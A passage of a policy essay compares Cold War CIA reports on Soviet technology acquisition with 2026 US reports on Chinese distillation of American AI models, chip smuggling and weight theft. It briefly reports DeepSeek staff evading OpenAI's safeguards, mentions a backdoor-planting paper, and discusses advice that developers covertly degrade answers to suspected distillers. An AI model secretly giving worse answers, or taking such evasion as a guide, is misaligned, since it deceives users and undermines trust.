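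Pchelintsev had reasons to deny a KGB failure, and he and Reed may be describing different events, since Reed placed the explosion in the summer. But if the CIA approved the operation only in January, it had little time to alter the software, get it to the Soviets and have it installed by April, or even by summer. *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013), on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, reported finding no American government documents on the explosion. The main evidence for the explosion is one memoir, while the deception operation is fairly well attested, by a participant writing in a CIA journal.

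### Allies, export law and Toshiba

In November 1982 Reagan announced that the allies, including Japan, had agreed to improve their monitoring of high-technology trade with the Soviet Union. At the same time he lifted American sanctions on oil and gas equipment, as Morgan reported. Those sanctions had hurt European companies, so the allies had a reason to agree that was unrelated to the CIA report.

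COCOM had also added items to its control list by September 1985, according to the update. The public report and the secret briefings may both have helped Washington argue for these additions. But the United States had been seeking wider controls since before 1982. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) trace the policy to the Bucy report of 1976, in which a Defense Department panel recommended controlling design and manufacturing know-how, not just products. After the invasion of Afghanistan, Washington also pressed its allies to restrict personal computers.

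Reagan signed the Export Administration Amendments Act on 12 July 1985, more than two months before the update appeared. The first report could have contributed to the act through the Senate hearings, which dealt at length with weak enforcement. But the 1979 act had been due to expire in 1983, so Congress had to revisit it anyway. Among other things, the amendments recognised that Commerce and Customs shared responsibility for enforcement and tried to clarify their roles, but GAO, the audit office of Congress, later found that both agencies were still conducting the same kind of criminal investigations.

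The Toshiba-Kongsberg case shows how little protection the reports gave. According to Lind and Mastanduno, American analysts discovered in 1987 that Soviet submarines had unusually advanced, quiet propellers. Investigators traced them to milling machines from the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine, with computer controls from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg. The sale took place in the early 1980s, about when the first report appeared. The 1985 update listed computer controls for metalworking machines among likely Soviet targets, but the Soviets had already bought them.

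Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests, but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. So its competitors' sales mattered more to it than general knowledge of the Soviet threat. The Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988 banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. Congress was responding to the submarines, and probably would have acted without either CIA paper.

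### Were universities leaking secrets?

The CIA's 1982 report presented scientific exchanges as a serious risk. Its main statistic came from a programme for graduate students and young faculty. In each of the previous two years, more than a third of about 50 research proposals had been completely unacceptable because of the technology that might be lost. The rejected proposals show what the Soviets wanted to study, but they aren't evidence that any technology leaked. The report also cited a Soviet scientist who had worked on fuel-air explosives in the United States and had "almost certainly" gone home to work on related weapons.

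The Reagan administration proposed persuading universities to reduce Soviet access to their research. Scientists feared that this would lead to excessive classification and end useful exchanges. A National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, examined the evidence in 1982. According to Morgan's summary, the panel concluded that a substantial amount of militarily relevant technology had reached the Soviet Union from various sources, but very little of it through universities and scientific exchanges.

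The figures in the update mostly support the panel. The Soviet Academy of Sciences and two state committees, which the update calls "overt and academic-related collectors", met about 20 percent of all satisfied requirements but only about 5 percent of the most significant ones. If 175 to 350 requirements were in the top group in 1976–80, these collectors met roughly 9 to 18 of them worldwide.

However, these percentages show who collected the information, not where it came from. The KGB and GRU also collected at scientific conferences, and the Soviets rated some of that material among the most significant for their military projects, but they estimated that the conference material saved about 100 man-years of work, compared with more than 1,000 from the F-18 radar documents. The academic-related collectors also dealt with businesses, so some of their 5 percent probably did not come from universities.

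Soviet collectors targeted about 20 American universities in the late 1970s and more than 60 in the early 1980s. They mostly wanted applied technology and engineering rather than basic research. The U.S. government found a rough match between the universities' visitors and Soviet military needs, but it had little evidence that particular scientists had orders to collect anything.

Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 on 21 September 1985, three days after the update's release. It provided that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and that the government should use classification where national security required control. The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. The policy was largely what the Academy had wanted. The update came too late to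 have influenced the text much, though officials may already have known its figures.

### Did the controls grow too broad?

Nunn complained in November 1982 that "by attempting to control everything", the United States had made it nearly impossible to control anything adequately. Enforcement could be indiscriminate even before Exodus. Time's *Halting strategic exports* reported that in May 1981 customs officers seized three crates from a Soviet airliner near Washington and found in them only goods not under embargo, including spare parts for a fertiliser factory.

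The National Academies' 1987 study of export controls, *Balancing the National Interest*, also argued that the control lists had become too long and were hurting American companies. Lind and Mastanduno give three reasons such lists grow. Civilian industry supports military power, so almost any technology can seem strategic. Presidents use controls to punish behaviour such as the invasion of Afghanistan. Politicians publicise embarrassing exports, which makes officials reluctant to remove anything. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that were on sale almost everywhere.

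The CIA papers may have added to the third pressure. The 1982 report publicised the military trucks from the Kama plant, and the update's annex listed Soviet gas masks, motor oil and rubber seals that had benefited from Western products. An official could learn from such a list what the Soviets found useful, but not which exports would be worth stopping.

The government argued in the update that the controls had made collection more difficult and costly than ever, noting that the Soviets met only about a third of their requirements each year. Some of the unmet requirements may have been new or unrealistic, so the whole shortfall cannot be credited to the controls. Hanson concluded that the embargo "probably" helped to delay Soviet military progress. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to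 an American lead of two to five years. *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence* (Kline and Hwang, 2021) likewise describes export controls as a way to delay an adversary rather than a permanent solution.

Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, are more sceptical. They note that the technology gap persisted when Washington relaxed controls in 1969 and when it tightened them ten years later. They attribute this mainly to the Soviet Union's own difficulty in absorbing technology, and report that earlier studies found no substantial evidence that controls had a significant effect. But a persistent gap does not show that controls did nothing, since it might have narrowed faster without them. The controls seem most likely to have caused a modest delay, at some cost to the Soviet Union.

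The VPK statistics cannot show whether the new measures of the 1980s increased that delay. Vetrov, the probable source of most of these figures, stopped supplying documents in 1982, before the expulsions and the new export law. The average number of requirements fulfilled was about 50 percent higher in the early 1980s than in the late 1970s, but this increase probably came before the measures and so is not evidence that they were failing.

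## How do public reports on the theft of AI models and chips compare?

No official or analyst appears to have proposed the CIA papers as a template for reporting on AI, so the comparison rests only on resemblance. People looking for a precedent chose others. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, David Feith reminded the House Intelligence Committee of Sputnik and the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project. The chairmen of two House committees pointed to Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment and DJI drones, which spread through the United States before the government acted.

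### The reports of 2026

Most of the AI reports concern distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had been distilling its Claude models without permission, using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. Toner (2026), who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, told a Senate committee that Anthropic's report was the most detailed of those from the three leading American developers.

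Anthropic had good evidence of what happened on its own service, but it could not see what the Chinese firms did with Claude's replies. The firms were also its competitors, which gave it an interest in how they were portrayed. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai noted that Anthropic used the same announcement to defend American export controls on AI chips.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* around 16 April. The report draws on court cases, company statements and press reports. Three of its eight findings concern things that Chinese firms could get legally. It uses "steal" in a "broader strategic sense" that includes conduct existing law does not clearly cover.

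Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that in the White House memo, the science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mainly Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" distillation. He promised to share intelligence on the campaigns with American AI companies. His reference to tens of thousands of proxy accounts may repeat Anthropic's figure. If so, the memo is not independent confirmation of that figure, and neither was the 1982 FBI testimony that repeated the CIA's report independent confirmation of the CIA's claims.

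The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) followed on 8 September with a joint advisory, the most detailed official account. CISA is the federal agency that helps protect civilian networks. The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three firms Anthropic had named, and listed American models that the firms had distilled and the skills they sought.

Some details in these lists are doubtful. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Two of the twelve, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after that period and long after DeepSeek first released R1 in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates are wrong. The list of 18 models for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had made free to download. These mistakes are a reason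 not to rely on individual entries in the lists, though they do not refute the main charge.

On 20 November, the House Select Committee on the CCP published the *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which it produced with the House Homeland Security Committee. The report is mainly about American companies' use of Chinese models, and the committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere. They also found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Their sources included the September advisory, so the finding is not fully independent of it. The report's classified annex may contain better evidence.

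### Side by side with the 1985 update

| | 1985 update | AI reports of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who directs collection | The VPK, through approved lists | Companies, "likely" with Chinese government awareness |
| What is sought | Documents and hardware for weapons research; equipment for production lines | Models' reasoning, coding and other skills; advanced chips; trade secrets |
| Channels | KGB, GRU, trade officials, private traders | Fraudulent accounts and resellers; front companies; insiders |
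| Quantities | About 100,000 documents and 6,000–10,000 pieces of hardware a year | Over 16 million exchanges with one developer's models; $2.5 billion of servers in one indictment |
| Share of attempts that succeed | About a third of requirements each year, fully or partly | Unknown |
| Benefit to the recipient | 1.4 billion rubles reported saved in 1976–80 | Faster and cheaper development, with no reliable figure |
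| Sources disclosed | Almost none | Company findings, court cases, press reports; some evidence is classified |
| Remedies | Counterintelligence and export controls | Detection, altered responses, shared intelligence, sanctions, tighter export controls |

The 1985 update has figures on the success and benefit of Soviet acquisitions because Soviet officials had compiled them. The AI reports come mostly from victims, investigators and prosecutors, who can see what was taken but seldom what happened to it afterward.

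The AI reports are more open about their sources than the CIA white papers were. Anyone can read an indictment, and Anthropic published its figures under its own name, whereas the 1985 update was anonymous.

One of the remedies resembles the deception operation that followed the Farewell dossier. The security agencies advised American developers to subtly alter their models' responses when they suspect malicious distillation, so that the copied data is less useful. Altered responses might also make the recipients distrust the rest of what they collect, as Weiss had hoped the flawed goods would. But unlike the CIA, AI companies would be doing this on a service with millions of ordinary customers. Toner warned that many measures against distillation would probably flag legitimate activity too. Some paying customers might then get worse answers without knowing it.

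### What 16 million exchanges leave out

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account. These figures don't measure how much capability anyone gained, because an exchange can be a one-line answer or a long worked solution, and the developer may never have used it for training.

A count of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, is a somewhat better measure. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that the exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on examples totalling 6.4 billion tokens. The paper concludes that even a third of the extracted tokens would exceed R1's examples "by orders of magnitude".

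That is an overstatement, since a third would be about 8 to 21 times as much. The firms' shares were also very unequal, with Anthropic attributing about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, it got between 1.4 billion and 3.6 billion tokens, fewer than the R1 examples contain.

The lawyer Bahrad Sokhansanj (2026) argued in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that these shares are a reason for doubt, because DeepSeek had the fewest exchanges but makes some of China's most powerful models. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, and OpenAI had separately told the House China committee that DeepSeek employees evaded its safeguards to extract reasoning.

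Evidence from the Chinese models themselves would be more useful than any count of requests. According to *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. Outsiders could check this claim if the government published its tests. Cheung also describes a study led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 to name OpenAI as its creator. These answers are suggestive, but a model can also pick up such statements from the many chatbot conversations on the public internet.

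CNAS acknowledged that nobody outside the Chinese companies can measure the gain from distillation directly. Doing so would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models do relatively well at software engineering and worse at abstract puzzles. Distillation from American models could explain this pattern, but so could their developers' concentration on commercially useful skills.

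CNAS therefore argued that well-funded firms in a fiercely competitive market would not go to this much trouble without some benefit. Their behaviour is good evidence of a benefit but not of its size. The US government reasoned similarly in 1985, when it took the growing number of Soviet requirements as a sign of success.

Estimates of how much distillation helps Chinese developers therefore vary widely. The security agencies called it the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. The House China committee went further in April, claiming that China could not field a competitive AI industry without Western equipment, chips and stolen model capabilities. Cheung is highly critical of Chinese distillation but called its role "not decisive". Toner thought it helped at least somewhat but was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Her view fits the public evidence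 best, since nobody has published a measurement that would support a stronger claim.

### Smuggled chips

Chip smuggling closely resembles the trade diversion of the 1980s. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two associates with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China. According to the House China committee's summary of the indictment, the defendants used dummy servers and fabricated documents to deceive auditors. These are allegations, but in a smaller case from December 2025, one defendant pleaded guilty to smuggling. In that case, smugglers exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which warehouse workers had relabelled with an invented brand name and declared as adapters.

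Richard Mueller's front companies used much the same methods, but the Super Micro case would be far larger than his known deliveries to the Soviet Union, even adjusted for inflation.

In a more elaborate diversion, the Chinese design firm Sophgo ordered nearly three million units of a key part for a Huawei AI processor from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, as if they were for its own products. The United States had barred Huawei from such supplies since 2020. Researchers found in 2024 that TSMC had made the part.

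Today's buyers can also use the equipment without importing it, which the Soviet Union mostly could not do. The House China committee cited reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was using about 36,000 advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia through a cloud company. American controls did not forbid this when the committee published its report in April. They also allowed some direct sales. The Commerce Department began considering licences for Nvidia's H200 chip in January, and according to press reports more than 400,000 of these chips could reach leading Chinese firms. A count of smuggled chips therefore covers only part of China's supply of American computing power, just as the Soviet diversion figures left out the Kama truck plant, which was equipped legally.

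### Stolen weights

Copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, would be much closer to classic espionage than distillation is. The thief would have the whole model without needing the research team or paying for the training, and could modify it freely. Distillation can only speed up or replace some of the steps in training a different model. Toner estimated that the file for a leading model runs to several terabytes, which makes it hard but not impossible to steal.

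Neither Toner nor the House China committee described a confirmed theft of a leading American model's weights. The known cases involve other secrets:

- In 2023 someone got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information on how it develops its technology.
- In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on 14 counts of economic espionage and trade secret theft. He had taken more than 1,000 files, many of them about Google's AI chips, while secretly working as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up.
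- In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American AI companies.

Toner did not attribute the first or the third to China. Ding is the best counterpart to William Bell, the radar engineer who sold secrets to a Polish intelligence officer. Both men were insiders with legitimate access, but Bell worked for the officer, while Ding was building his own business.

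There is no public case of stolen weights, but companies may have failed to notice a theft or kept it quiet. The motive for theft is also growing. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently, but that leading models now give an advantage in cyber operations. Anthropic had withheld one such model, Mythos, from general release, so China could not test it as a customer. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

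### Is distillation theft?

American developers forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, so unauthorised distillation is at least a breach of contract. Sokhansanj argues that current law gives little support for calling distillation theft. Copyright can protect a model's software, but a distiller never sees it. Text that an AI writes without enough human authorship has no copyright. Distillation alone does not copy a patented method. Trade secret law protects information that its owner tries to keep secret, but anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary replies.

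The best counterargument is that thousands of false accounts can collect much more than any ordinary customer could. An American appeals court accepted similar reasoning in *Compulife v. Newman*, when it allowed a trade secret claim over the mass copying of insurance quotes from a public website. Sokhansanj considers that case different, because the quotes came from a proprietary database and the dispute also involved copied software. He accepts that a trade secret claim would be stronger if distillers had obtained a model's full private reasoning, but wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. In September the security agencies listed extracting step-by-step reasoning among the companies' tactics. The legal argument now depends a good deal on whether the companies got the full private reasoning or only what a model will write out when asked.

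Computer fraud law may be more promising. In 2021 the Supreme Court interpreted the main federal statute as covering access to forbidden parts of a computer system, which excludes most breaches of a website's terms. But a company that returns under a false name after the provider has cut it off may well be breaking the law. Sokhansanj therefore suggests that the government pursue the deception rather than distillation itself.

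The House China committee wanted Congress to treat unauthorised distillation as industrial espionage. Its proposed definition would cover anyone who breaks a developer's terms by using a model's outputs to improve a competing model, even if they use their real name. Sokhansanj objects that the word "theft" has no limit if it covers every breach of terms. Unauthorised distillation is also common in the United States. Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to each other. This makes it harder to argue that distillation is theft in itself, though it does not excuse the use of false accounts.

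Chinese responses have ranged from denial to legal argument. The Chinese embassy called the White House's accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Han Shuo, a scholar at Xiangtan University whose work Cheung describes, argued that the American companies' terms are practically unenforceable, because copyright protects how something is expressed and distillation copies what a model does. Han proposed a Chinese law that would let developers distil foreign models for a set fee, whether or not the owners agreed.

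### How much does Beijing direct?

The security agencies wrote that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Some other American claims are stronger. Mahmood, a witness before the House China committee in April, spoke of a "state-backed campaign", and the committee called the conduct "strategically directed". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* interpreted the agencies as saying that Beijing tacitly encourages the practice without directing it.

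The agencies did not explain how they had reached their judgement, though they described distillation as a strategy across the whole Chinese AI sector. Others have offered three kinds of evidence. One comes from CNAS, which noted that the three campaigns Anthropic found followed a similar pattern and suggested that they might be coordinated. But the House China committee described a large commercial market in unauthorised access, whose customers include major Chinese companies and universities. Firms that buy from the same resellers would look alike even without coordination.

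The committee argued that the resellers' traffic passes through two state-owned telecommunications companies, which Chinese law obliges to cooperate with the authorities. That gives the state a way to find out about the resellers' activity, but it could learn about much other internet traffic in China the same way.

Cheung relies on publications by researchers with military ties. In one study, members of a military unit distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarise computer code. Such papers show that parts of the Chinese state were interested in distillation and practised it, but not that anyone in government told DeepSeek or Moonshot what to collect. Cheung also seems to overstate the relevance of some of them. He presents one paper as a way to hide distillation attacks, but according to its title, it is about planting a backdoor in a model that several parties train together.

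The Chinese government almost certainly knew of the accusations after Anthropic's announcement in February, so saying that it was aware of them claims little. Saying that it directed the distillation is a much stronger claim. The 1985 update supported such a claim about the Soviet programme with the VPK's own collection assignments, but the American government has published nothing comparable about Chinese distillation.
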